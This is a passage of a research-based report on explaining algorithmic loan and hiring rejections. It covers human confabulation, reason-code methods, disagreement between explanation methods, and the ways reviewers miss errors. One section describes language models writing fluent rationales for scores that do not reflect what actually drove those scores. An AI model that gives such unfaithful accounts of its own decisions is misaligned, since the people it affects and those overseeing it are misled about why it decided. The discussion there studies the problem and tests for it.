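There is more limited evidence that staff outside this bank are under similar pressure. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 workers in the United States, including five bank employees whose automated systems approved or denied loans. It describes an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers have to answer for outcomes that the AI decided, and argues that these workers need explanations and alternatives they can offer when talking to customers. This need does not establish that the five bank employees were inventing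 explanations.

The clearest parallel comes from transport. In *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 drivers for a South Korean ride-pooling service whose software sets the routes. When passengers complained about a detour, drivers had to explain it without being able to see why the software had chosen it. One said the route had changed because another passenger had joined, an explanation partly supported by the new pickup the driver could see on the route. Another said it was the most efficient route overall, trusting that the system worked as intended. Both answered because passengers tended to blame drivers who said nothing, and passengers' ratings counted towards drivers' evaluations.

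A reviewer who can override the model is better able to explain the decision. One credit-risk expert told Züger and colleagues that an analyst may have reasons to give a poor rating less weight and approve the loan. The analyst can give the customer those reasons first-hand, although people can be wrong about why they made their own decisions.

### False reasons that people believe

*Telling More Than We Can Know*, published in 1977 by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, reviews experiments in which people misreported the causes of their own behaviour. In one, researchers asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually all of them said no when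 asked directly whether it had mattered.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what caused their own judgements. When asked for the cause, people give one that seems plausible, based on widely shared beliefs. They are not lying, and they do not feel they are guessing.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in a hiring experiment, also in 1977. Participants read the file of a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre and rated her on qualities such as likeability and intelligence. The researchers varied facts in the file, including her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview, and compared groups to measure how much each fact changed the ratings. Participants' reports of what had influenced them were mostly inaccurate, except about their ratings of intelligence. Their reports closely matched the estimates of people who had not read the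 file and were only guessing how such facts would affect someone's opinion.

If people explain their own judgements little better than outsiders do, both may be looking for a cause that usually makes sense. A loan consultant who has seen hundreds of rejections for bad credit may sincerely believe that the latest one has the same cause. This would explain a confident guess about a missing credit entry. It does not explain the consultant who asked how the customer would know, because that consultant was choosing a convenient story.

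*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005) describes an effect that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues called choice blindness. In their experiment, 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive one. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had not picked, then asked them to explain their choice.

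Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those who said later that they had suspected something. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details found only in the photograph they had turned down. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen was not wearing any.

In 2010 Hall, Johansson and colleagues tested the same idea on 180 supermarket shoppers, who tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose their favourite. The researchers then secretly swapped it for the other one before the shoppers sampled it again. The shoppers noticed no more than about a third of the swaps.

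Something similar could happen in a personnel department. A recruiter might confirm forty rejections prepared by software, and a month later a candidate might ask for the reason. The file records the rejection as the recruiter's decision. The recruiter sees a gap in the CV and sincerely gives that as the reason, though nobody had considered it at the time. The photograph experiments make this plausible but did not test it. Picking a face takes seconds and has no consequences, whereas a professional may remember an unusual file well.

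Critics have also questioned how much the experiments show about self-knowledge. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that researchers often establish a cause by comparing groups, but each participant sees only one version of the task and so can't be expected to report the difference. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2014 review that the stockings result may have arisen because shoppers inspected the pairs from left to right, compared each with the previous one, and leaned towards the latest. If so, they were judging quality, as they said, and position affected their choices only through the order of inspection.

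Other work suggests that people can report more if someone questions them differently. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had decided. With this help, they detected 80% of the swaps. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report their thoughts most reliably while working on a task, and much less reliably when someone later asks them why they did something.

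An employer or lender can have reviewers write down their reasons when they decide, and keep the model's output in the same record. Staff can then check any later explanation against that record. Reviewers may still write whatever sounds acceptable, but they will find it harder to change their reasons a month later without anyone noticing.

### Satisfying a customer without giving the cause

Customers may be satisfied with an explanation that leaves out the cause of the rejection. In *Denied by an (unexplainable) algorithm*, Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues (2022) compared what they call teleological explanations, which give an algorithm's purpose, with mechanistic explanations, which describe how it works. For example, "We do this to protect you from debt" is teleological, while "Your debts exceed 40% of your income" is mechanistic.

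*How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by members of the research team at the business school INSEAD, describes their field test with an e-commerce platform. The platform's algorithm blocked purchases by buyers it classified as having insufficient funds. MSI, a marketing research institute that hosted a talk about the work, calls the platform a financial service provider. The sample was 16,399 declined purchases, worth about $164 on average.

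In its standard message, the company told customers it had blocked the purchase because of "customer-related issues". For every seventh purchase, roughly 2,340 in total, the researchers added a sentence saying the company blocked such purchases to ensure its customers' financial well-being. The added sentence did not mention the buyer's funds or anything the buyer could do.

Every customer who received the standard message contacted support. Those who also saw the statement of purpose were 7.4 percent less likely to do so, and support staff closed their enquiries almost two hours faster on average. Purchase completion rates did not fall, which counts against the idea that more of these customers had given up.

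The effect was real but modest, since more than nine in ten customers who saw the extra sentence still contacted support. The figures are also hard to apply to a bank, because everyone in the baseline complained, while a disappointed bank customer may just leave. The field test recorded only what customers did, and the evidence that they found such explanations satisfying comes from the team's online experiments.

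In those experiments, participants who could not change the outcome found being told the purpose as satisfying as being told how the algorithm worked. They preferred either explanation to none, and even preferred an explanation that revealed unfair treatment to getting no explanation. Participants who were told that "a complicated black-box algorithm" had selected them, and that no one could explain it, found this less fair and less satisfying than hearing only the purpose.

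An honest consultant at the German bank would often have had to say much the same. The consultant who blamed inflation also offered a purpose for the rejection, protecting the customer from over-indebtedness, which closely resembles the sentence in the field test. The online results suggest why customers might accept such a story more readily than the truth, although the consultants in Mayer and colleagues' study were not especially persuasive. A bank customer can compare the story with their own finances.

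Participants' preferences changed when they could try again. In an experiment based on a visual test, those who learned where they had gone wrong were more likely to use a second attempt and were more satisfied than those who heard only a general statement of purpose. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* acknowledges in its abstract that a statement of purpose withholds information that might help customers reverse a refusal or prevent another. In the INSEAD article, the researchers recognise that less forthcoming companies could use such statements to avoid transparency.

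Rejected loan applicants can often try again by correcting an entry, repaying a debt or asking for a smaller amount, but only if they know what to change. A customer who believes the explanation about a new income threshold may wait a year for a pay rise when the real problem was a mistyped salary.

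## Reasons generated by software and how they go wrong

Staff who explain a rejection often start from a reason that software produced. The software can calculate that reason in several ways, and two correct calculations can give different reasons for the same rejection.

### Points lost on a scorecard

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor, such as income or credit history, and adds them up. To explain a rejection, the software compares the applicant's points on each factor with another group's average and lists the factors with the largest gaps as the reasons.

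Suppose a lender calculates an applicant's score as 2 × income index + 3 × credit-history index and sets the pass mark at 200. An applicant with an income index of 40 and a credit-history index of 20 scores 80 + 60 = 140, so the lender rejects her.

| Comparison group | Average income index | Average history index | Group's score | Points she loses on income | Points she loses on history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
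| All applicants | 60 | 30 | 210 | 40 | 30 |
| Applicants just above the pass mark | 45 | 37 | 201 | 10 | 51 |

The main reason software gives for rejecting loan applicants can depend on whom it compares them with, even when its calculations are correct. For example, one applicant's main problem is income when she is compared with all applicants, but it is credit history, by a wide margin, when she is compared with people who were narrowly approved.

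United States law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a credit denial, and it allows them to identify those reasons by comparing the applicant with either of two groups. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official commentary on Regulation B, describes one method that uses the average for applicants "at or slightly above the minimum passing score" and another that uses the average for all applicants. It also accepts any method that gives substantially similar results to either. Two lenders with identical scorecards could therefore give the same applicant different main reasons.

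If there were only two factors, a lender could list both. A real scorecard may have many more, but according to the commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The choice of comparison group can then determine which factors she hears about.

Points lost account exactly for the gap between the applicant's score and the group's, but they don't show that the weights are sensible or that the entries are true. A conventional scorecard also ignores context when it assigns points. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) points out that using 85% of the available credit earns the same points in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent arrears. Machine-learning models can treat those two files differently, but they have no fixed table of points to subtract.

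### Shapley values

Shapley values are a way to divide a score among factors when the effect of one factor depends on the others. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In credit scoring, the players are the factors, and the payoff is the difference between the rejected applicant's score and the score of a comparison record, such as an approved applicant's.

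The calculation starts with the approved applicant's record and replaces its values with the rejected applicant's, one factor at a time. Each replacement moves the score by some amount. The software repeats this for every possible order of replacement and averages the movements for each factor. In symbols, the Shapley value of factor *j* is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

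*N* is the set of all *n* factors, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *j*. The term *v(S)* is the model's score for a mixed record, with the rejected applicant's values for the factors in *S* and the approved applicant's values for the rest. The term in square brackets is the change in score when *j* also switches to the rejected applicant's value. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* switch before *j*.

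The Shapley values always add up to the difference between the two scores. On the two-factor scorecard above, the order of the factors makes no difference, because a drop of one income point always lowers the score by two points. The Shapley values therefore equal the points lost and change with the comparison group in the same way.

The averaging matters when factors interact. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the model's measure of default risk by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments and recent credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5, respectively.

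Credit use gets the full 4 in the half of the orders where it switches after credit history, and nothing in the other half, so its Shapley value is 2. Credit history also has a value of 2. A notice with room for two reasons will list missed payments and inquiries, even though correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the risk measure by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit-use entry was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

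Ranking factors by how much the result changes when each one changes alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. Each factor then appears to have no effect, although together they caused the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the lender has to justify its ranking by the notice's purpose, because mathematics cannot determine which ranking is right.

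A lender that chooses one of the two comparison groups in the commentary can still get different main reasons for the same rejection, depending on whom it includes in that group. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available credit. When they compared this applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, delinquency was the largest factor. When they kept the model and the applicant's record the same but chose people who had narrowly passed and had more similar delinquency histories, credit use became the largest factor.

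A rejected applicant wants to know what kept her from passing, which is a good reason to compare her with people near the pass mark. Shanklin and colleagues make this argument about a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. The procedure allows this comparison, but the researchers' own example compares applicants with a much stronger profile, set at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

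A factor can also have a large Shapley value but add little to what the lender already knows about the applicant's risk. Missed payments, inquiries and heavy credit use can all be signs of the same financial trouble. Once a lender knows about the missed payments and inquiries, heavy credit use may add little information about default, even if it accounts for a large share of the score difference.

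### Simple rules fitted to imitate the model

Another approach explains a decision using a simpler model that behaves like the original for similar applicants. The best-known method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), creates many slightly altered versions of the applicant's record and runs the original model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results and uses the weights as the explanation.

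For the applicant who scored 140, LIME would recover weights of 2 and 3 if it worked directly with the two indices. These weights correctly show how the score would respond to a small change in either index. Unlike the table, they don't show how many points she lost compared with anyone else.

A related method, Anchors, searches for an if-then rule. It might find that applicants with a debt-collection account and an income below €2,000 are nearly always rejected, whatever their other entries. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines the precision of such a rule as the share of sampled nearby records fitting the rule that receive the same decision. A rule with 95% precision fails for one in twenty of these records.

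The page of bullet points that the German bank gave its consultants was also a set of approximate rules. Such rules can describe fairly well how the model tends to treat similar applicants but still be wrong about a particular applicant. A consultant who sees only the rules cannot tell how closely they match the model's behavior.

### The smallest change that would reverse the outcome

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been €5,000 higher". To find one, the software searches for a record that is as similar as possible to the applicant's but gets the opposite decision. The software only has to run the model and does not need access to its internal workings.

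The applicant in the scorecard example needs 60 more points. She could get them by raising either her income index from 40 to 70 or her history index from 20 to 40. The history change is smaller in index points (20 versus 30), but the income change is smaller as a percentage (75% versus 100%), so someone has to choose the measure before the software can find the "smallest" change.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, emphasise that many counterfactuals can be true at once. In their example, a job candidate, Kenji, would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, but also if he were white. An employer that reports only the smallest change might mention only the experience. That explanation would be true and would give him something to work on, but it would hide his grounds for a complaint.

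Checking for every such problem requires many tests. A model might reject a nonwhite woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. A test that changes one attribute at a time would miss this, so attributes must also be changed in combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

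A counterfactual's one real advantage is that anyone with access to the model can check it by changing the entry and rerunning the case. But it does not show the applicant how to make the change, or whether she can. It may also treat linked facts as separate, for example by assuming that income can rise while savings stay the same. A customer who is told she needed €5,000 more income still doesn't know what income the bank had on file.

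### Measured disagreement between methods

Because these methods are designed to answer different questions, their explanations will sometimes differ. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 said they had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

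The researchers then ran six methods on four datasets. The methods included LIME and KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values. One of the datasets, German Credit, describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. A simple measure of agreement is the fraction of top features that two methods share. If each method lists five features and three appear on both lists, the agreement is 0.6. Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank or push the result in the same direction.

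The explanation methods disagreed more on the loan data than on criminal defendants' records, which had only seven features. They disagreed at least as much when explaining a neural network as when explaining a simple statistical formula. Even on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarizes the results as median rank correlations below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings) between methods widely treated as interchangeable. The original results vary more than this suggests. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 on photographs, but on news articles both agreed much less with the other methods. So no single figure describes how far two methods will differ on a lender's own model.

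*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also argues that disagreement is evidence about the methods only when they use the same comparison record and the same rule for replacing values. Otherwise, each method may be correctly answering a different question, as in the two rows of the scorecard table. This is a fair objection to treating every disagreement as a mistake, but it gives little help to a lender that has to choose one list of reasons to send. In Krishna and colleagues' follow-up study, 86% of data scientists' responses about resolving disagreements were based on arbitrary habits, such as using a favourite method, or were admissions of not knowing.

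The objection does not apply when one method gives different reasons for the same decision. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports rerunning the same Shapley-based software on the same model and German Credit applicant. One run highlighted the loan amount and the applicant's existing credit lines. Another highlighted savings, the checking account and credit history. The model had rejected this applicant with high confidence, so a close decision does not explain the changing reasons.

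Random sampling is one source of such variation. An exact calculation for 20 separate features needs the model's score for over a million mixed records, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. A lender can avoid sampling by grouping related features. Sudjianto and Burakov used six groups, which took only 64 model runs per comparison record, and calculated the values exactly. However, grouping makes the reasons less detailed. If the group for credit cards and similar borrowing ranks first, the applicant still doesn't know whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

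### Whether an explanation can show that a rejection was wrong

People often expect an explanation to reveal a bad decision. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chance of approval. That seems absurd, so she might cite it as proof that the model got her case wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if a rejected applicant is told a larger loan would have helped her, this is only weak evidence that her own rejection was a mistake. Even if she is right that a larger loan should never help, she has shown only that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere among records similar to hers. Most models make errors somewhere, and this one's estimate for her own record may still be accurate.

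Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar argument about counterfactuals. A model might reject one applicant but approve a nearly identical one who earns €10 more. If the two should get the same decision, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval. Anchors have the same limit. If an anchor's rule conflicts with common sense, the model mishandles some nearby case, but not necessarily this one. Freiesleben and colleagues prove these results mathematically and give counterexamples. They assess Shapley values only in a footnote, where they object that one version relies heavily on the model's predictions for records very different from the applicant's.

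They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a rejection:

- **Wrong data.** The applicant proves that an entry was false, and the model approves her once someone corrects it.
- **Missing facts.** She has relevant evidence that the model does not use, like the severance payment that covered a German customer until his pension began.
- **Conflicting models.** Other models, built in the same way and equally well supported by the data, would have approved her.

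Suppose 30 of 100 equally good models would approve a loan applicant and 70 would reject her. A model picked at random has a 30% chance of being wrong about her if rejection is correct, and a 70% chance if approval is correct. These are the chances of picking a model that gets her case wrong, so they don't show whether a particular rejection is wrong. If rejection is correct, all 70 models that reject her are right. The split is a good reason for a reviewer to look at her file, but it doesn't show that she would repay.

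Huang and Grote are more optimistic about one use of counterfactuals. They think the candidate is entitled to demand a review if he would have got an interview had he been white, even if race was not the main reason for his rejection. The two papers can both be right because Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether the model misjudged what the applicant's data warranted, while Huang and Grote also count a decision as contestable when it depends on something the employer had no right to use. Huang and Grote also require less evidence, only enough to start a review.

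### Written rationales from language models

Some recruitment platforms assess applications with large language models, which can give a score and write a fluent paragraph justifying it. A recruiter may find this paragraph much easier to use than a list of weights.

The methods described so far test the scoring model by running it on altered records. A language model instead generates a rationale from the application and, if the score came first, from that score, without running such a test. The rationale can therefore match the CV perfectly and still leave out what produced the score.

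For example, a model might give a candidate 4 out of 10 and write that she lacks experience in project management. Her CV may show none, but if the model would give the same 4 after someone added five years of it, her lack of experience didn't affect the score. A recruiter who repeats the model's explanation without checking this may be giving her a fabricated reason, even if the description of her CV is accurate.

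Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Shanklin and colleagues describe two tests of it that suit written applications. The first checks whether the model still gives about the same result when it sees only the passages that the explanation cites, and the second checks whether the result changes when those passages are deleted.

The two tests can conflict. Suppose a candidate writes that he has no driving licence and cannot work weekends, and either statement is enough for a low score. A rationale that cites only the licence passes the first test, because that statement alone still produces a low score, but fails the second, because the score stays low without it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A vendor that advertises faithful rationales should therefore say which test it ran.

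*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) adapts the smallest-change method to models that generate text. An employer could apply the same idea to screening by changing one item in a CV, such as the name of a university, and running the CV again. If the score changes but the rationale doesn't mention the university, the rationale is incomplete. The tester would have to run each version several times to separate the effect of the change from ordinary variation, because Privacy International found that the same CV can get different scores for identical posts.

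A more modest safeguard is to make the model quote the candidate. Alsayed tested this in *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), using invented interview answers for jobs in software, customer support and operations. The model had to classify each answer as positive evidence of a skill, negative evidence or too little evidence to judge. A separate program then checked that any supporting quotation appeared in the answer.

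This catches a quotation the model made up. Alsayed acknowledges that it does not show that the quotation supports the rating. The study also did not test whether the quoted words had led the model to give that rating.

Alsayed also had a language model write each answer in a standard, a conversational and a concise style. If all three had the same content, the strictest version of the system gave a recommendation only when it was the same for all three. This check is also useful for rationales, because a recommendation that changes with the style cannot be based only on the content that the rationale cites.

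Such checks can also hold back recommendations that match the reference answers. In the final test of 216 answers, the system that classified evidence without checking quotations or styles made about 200 firm recommendations, about 9 of which disagreed with the reference answers. The strictest version made 184, with 7 disagreements. The style check held back 11 recommendations that the system would otherwise have made, and 10 of them matched the reference. A plain scoring system, which only gave marks from 1 to 4, had 3 disagreements but made only 154 recommendations.

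These small differences do not show that any version judges candidates better, because the answers were synthetic and the reference answers came from rubrics and AI-assisted labels rather than independent human judges. A reviewer can still use the quotations as a starting point, reading each passage in context and deciding whether it supports the rating.

### When an approximate reason still helps

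A reason can be useful without describing the model perfectly. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the act's 1976 amendments, which says that consumers benefit from learning that the problem was, for instance, a short residence in the area or a recent change of job. If an applicant who has lived at the same address for twelve years is told that her residence was too short, she will notice the error at once, without needing to know how many points she lost.

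This works only if the reason points to the faulty entry. Suppose the applicant who scored 140 has a history index of 20 because the credit bureau confused her with someone else. Her index should be 42, which would raise her score to 80 + 126 = 206, a pass. A notice that lists both income and credit history will lead her to the mistake, even if they are in the wrong order, but one that lists only income won't. Ranking errors therefore do little harm unless they push the faulty factor off the list.

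The reason must also be specific enough to check. If the reason is "credit history", she knows which record to request, but the German tool's "unstable financial situation" could refer to almost anything. Someone must then be able to correct the entry and run the application again, which even staff in a relay role can often do.

A lender can help applicants find errors more directly by showing them the data. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend this and would also let applicants try other values in the model. Huang and Grote propose something similar but would limit the number of tries. In Belton and colleagues' experiment, most participants spotted the wrong entry when they had the correct facts in front of them. Applicants usually know the correct facts about their own income and address.

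The defence is much weaker when the data are correct and the applicant wants to know what to change. If the lender says income was the main reason, she might raise her income index to 60, the average for all applicants. She would then score 180, and the lender would reject her again. If it names credit history and she raises that index to 37, the average for people just above the pass mark, she would score 191 and still fail. To plan a second application, she needs to know that a history index of 40 would be enough with her present income, and that the lender will still use the same scorecard when she reaches it.

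## Why approvals and recommendations go unexamined

An applicant who gets a loan has no reason to ask how the bank decided, but one who is refused may ask at once, and then someone has to answer. Without anyone planning it, staff can end up reopening a few rejections because customers complained and reviewing none of the approvals.

### Who asks for a second look

Customers have a reason to look for errors when their applications are rejected, but not when they are approved. Suppose a customer earns €2,900 a month, but a bank employee types €2,090 and the software rejects the loan application. The customer protests and proves the mistake with a payslip. If the next customer earns €2,090 and the employee types €2,900, the software approves the loan and the customer signs, perhaps for more than she can repay.

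The tool itself can add to the imbalance. At the German bank that Mayer and colleagues studied, the tool produced a page of reasons only when it rejected a loan. A consultant who doubted an approval could see the loan's conditions but had no stated reasons to check against the customer's file.

Sales targets also give officers a reason not to reopen approvals, since they may lose the sale, whereas reopening a rejection may gain them one. The officers in Berg and colleagues' study, who earned bonuses for volume, mostly reworked applications that had failed. Officers also save time by accepting an approval when the customer is ready to sign.

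A lender can change what it rewards. Chen and colleagues found that judging loan officers on both the quantity and the quality of the loans they approved made their soft information more valuable and reduced the harm from conflicts of interest. But it also worsened the effects of mental fatigue and of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice. And when quality is measured on approved loans, an officer can protect the score by refusing anyone doubtful.

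A refusal doesn't guarantee a second look either. Many of the German bank's customers found the explanation odd and left without arguing.

While a bank may neglect its wrongful approvals, an employer may instead neglect its wrongful rejections. A senior manager who interviews a weak candidate will complain. At the consumer goods company that Mayer and colleagues studied, one manager asked after an interview, "Why did she even pass the first selection round?" Such complaints mattered to recruiters because their appraisals depended partly on interview results. No manager could complain about a good candidate who never reached the interview, and the candidate may not know enough to complain.

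### What the field studies observed

There is little direct evidence that staff accept a model's approvals without question. In their study of the bank, Mayer and colleagues describe consultants puzzling over rejections but report no case in which a consultant doubted an approval and let it through. The consultants had no power to stop approvals anyway, so we can't infer from their passing them on how carefully they would have used such a power.

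The recruitment evidence is more direct, though it consists of a few remarks. One senior manager said that when candidates arrived with so much data and had passed "robust rounds", you think "these people must have something". A recruiter described deliberately withholding judgement, treating personal impressions as observations and showing managers the AI's output as objectively as possible.

Another manager had interviewed a candidate who struck people as either excellent or unsuitable. The manager admired her intelligence and doubted her motivation, but would hire her, partly because she had the highest AI score. The manager had examined the candidate, so the decision was not rubber-stamping. It might have been automation bias if the doubts were justified, but only her later performance could show whether they were.

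These remarks are decent evidence that a score can reassure a manager or tip a close decision at this company. They do not show how often this happened, and all of them concern candidates the tool had already let through.

### Decisions whose outcome nobody sees

To improve with practice, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong, and in lending they get only part of that information.

| Model's output | Reviewer's decision | What the lender later learns |
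|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Whether the customer repays |
| Approve | Reject | Nothing |
| Reject | Reject | Nothing |
| Reject | Approve | Whether the customer repays |

Suppose a model rejects 100 applicants, and the reviewer approves 5 of them and confirms the other 95 rejections. A year later, four of the five are repaying and one has defaulted. Suppose also that 15 of the 95 would have repaid. The reviewer has made 16 mistakes, but the bank's records show only the default.

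That one visible mistake was an override, so the reviewer may conclude that overriding is risky and confirming is safe. The four successes are also weak evidence about the other 95 applicants, because the reviewer chose the five applicants to approve for looking unusually strong.

Past decisions determine which cases get an outcome, or label. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Employers face it too, because they see how the people they hired perform but rarely hear how rejected candidates did elsewhere. One seed sorter whom Mayer and colleagues studied sometimes disagreed with the sorting machine, then heard from buyers that the seed was good and concluded that the machine was better at the job. But buyers could report only on the seed they received, not on seed that had been rejected.

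Lenders can estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice known as reject inference. The simplest versions assume that rejected applicants would repay at the same rate as approved applicants with similar files. This assumption fails when staff rejected people for reasons not recorded in the file.

A more reliable method is for the lender to approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject, accept the extra defaults, and see how many repay. An employer can spend a few hours interviewing a random sample of rejected candidates to learn how they interview, though this wouldn't show how they would have done the job.

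### Choosing not to see the reason

Reviewers may choose not to open an explanation even when they can. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, the Harvard economist Alex Chan (2026) had participants act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender, with the help of an AI's default predictions.

*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes a study of 2,512 people recruited online. Each participant reviewed pairs of unemployed borrowers who needed money for living expenses. An AI put one borrower's default risk below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the low-risk borrower, or override it and fund both.

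Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025) set out a plan in advance to give half the participants a fixed bonus and the other half a bonus only if the loan was repaid. According to Altiorem's summary of the study, *Preference for explainable AI*, these small bonuses were $0.50 for the first group and $1.00 for the second.

Some participants would always see an explanation, some would never see one, and the rest could choose whether to see one. Those given the choice would get no hint about the explanation's content, a hint that the AI might use financial factors, or a hint that it might use demographic ones. In a comparison version, Chan planned to replace the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even.

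In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants with a stake in repayment were more eager than the others to see the scores. But when the study drew attention to fairness, these participants became about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. Altiorem puts the increase at 8.8 points.

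The gap between the two pay groups almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced race and gender. If participants had skipped explanations only to save time, the gap should have remained. This is good evidence that they were avoiding something they expected to find uncomfortable.

Participants who acted on their discomfort could also lose bonus money. When an explanation revealed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, participants were 7.4 points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally, according to Altiorem. A participant who never opened the explanation could follow the AI and protect the bonus without learning whether race and gender had affected the prediction. Other participants, who could pay to reduce the decision-makers' earnings, imposed 51% higher penalties on people who had chosen not to find out.

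These results don't show how many errors a bank's own reviewers would miss. The participants were playing a role for about a dollar, whereas a loan officer has a job to keep and may have to justify the decision to an auditor. Overriding the AI in this experiment also meant lending to someone with a predicted default risk above 90%. Participants may have done that because they objected to how the AI had judged the borrower, even if they didn't expect the borrower to repay.

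People still undervalued explanations in a second experiment, where fairness was not at issue. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. They said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap had caused the label. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

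The explanation was now more useful because participants knew that the gap was harmless, so they could discount the label if the gap had caused it. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when someone had taken them through the reasoning.

A loan adviser can easily make the same mistake. The German adviser had this kind of private knowledge about a customer, whose severance payment would last until his pension began. To use it well, the adviser also had to know whether the software had rejected the customer for his zero income or for another reason.

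In a Spanish version of Rand's article carried by Infobae, Chan advises firms to train staff to review and document explanations and to give them incentives to do it. That addresses avoidance, but people can read an explanation without checking the advice. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports on research in which narrative explanations led people to make fewer "productive overrides", meaning correct departures from flawed advice, because they relied on the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

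### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Reviewers may also stop checking because the AI is usually right. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets this out in a simple model. A recruiter gains 1 for a correct decision and can spend effort, *C*, to examine the candidate and be certain of the answer. Following the AI takes no effort but is sometimes wrong. The recruiter will therefore examine the candidate only if the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds *C*.

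Suppose *C* is 0.2. If the AI has a 25% chance of being wrong about a candidate, examining her is worth the effort, and the recruiter will decide correctly. If a better AI has only a 15% chance of being wrong, the recruiter follows it and is wrong 15% of the time. The better AI leads to worse decisions, even though the recruiter acts sensibly in both cases. This assumes that an examination always finds the truth. Dell'Acqua accepts that this is a simplification but argues that the same tension would remain if effort only improved the odds of finding it.

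He then ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters from an online freelance platform. They earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answer for every candidate, including those the recruiters turned down.

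Recruiters worked either without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or practically always. Those with an AI knew what accuracy to expect. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after every decision. The main results come from the next 32, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI support | Followed the AI | Time per application | Correct decisions |
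|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Practically perfect | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

The times and accuracy figures for the AI groups add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages of the group without AI.

Recruiters with the AI that was 85% accurate were right only 74% of the time. They would have done better by accepting every recommendation, but they overrode the AI often enough to lose much of its advantage. Recruiters followed even the practically perfect AI no more than 85% of the time.

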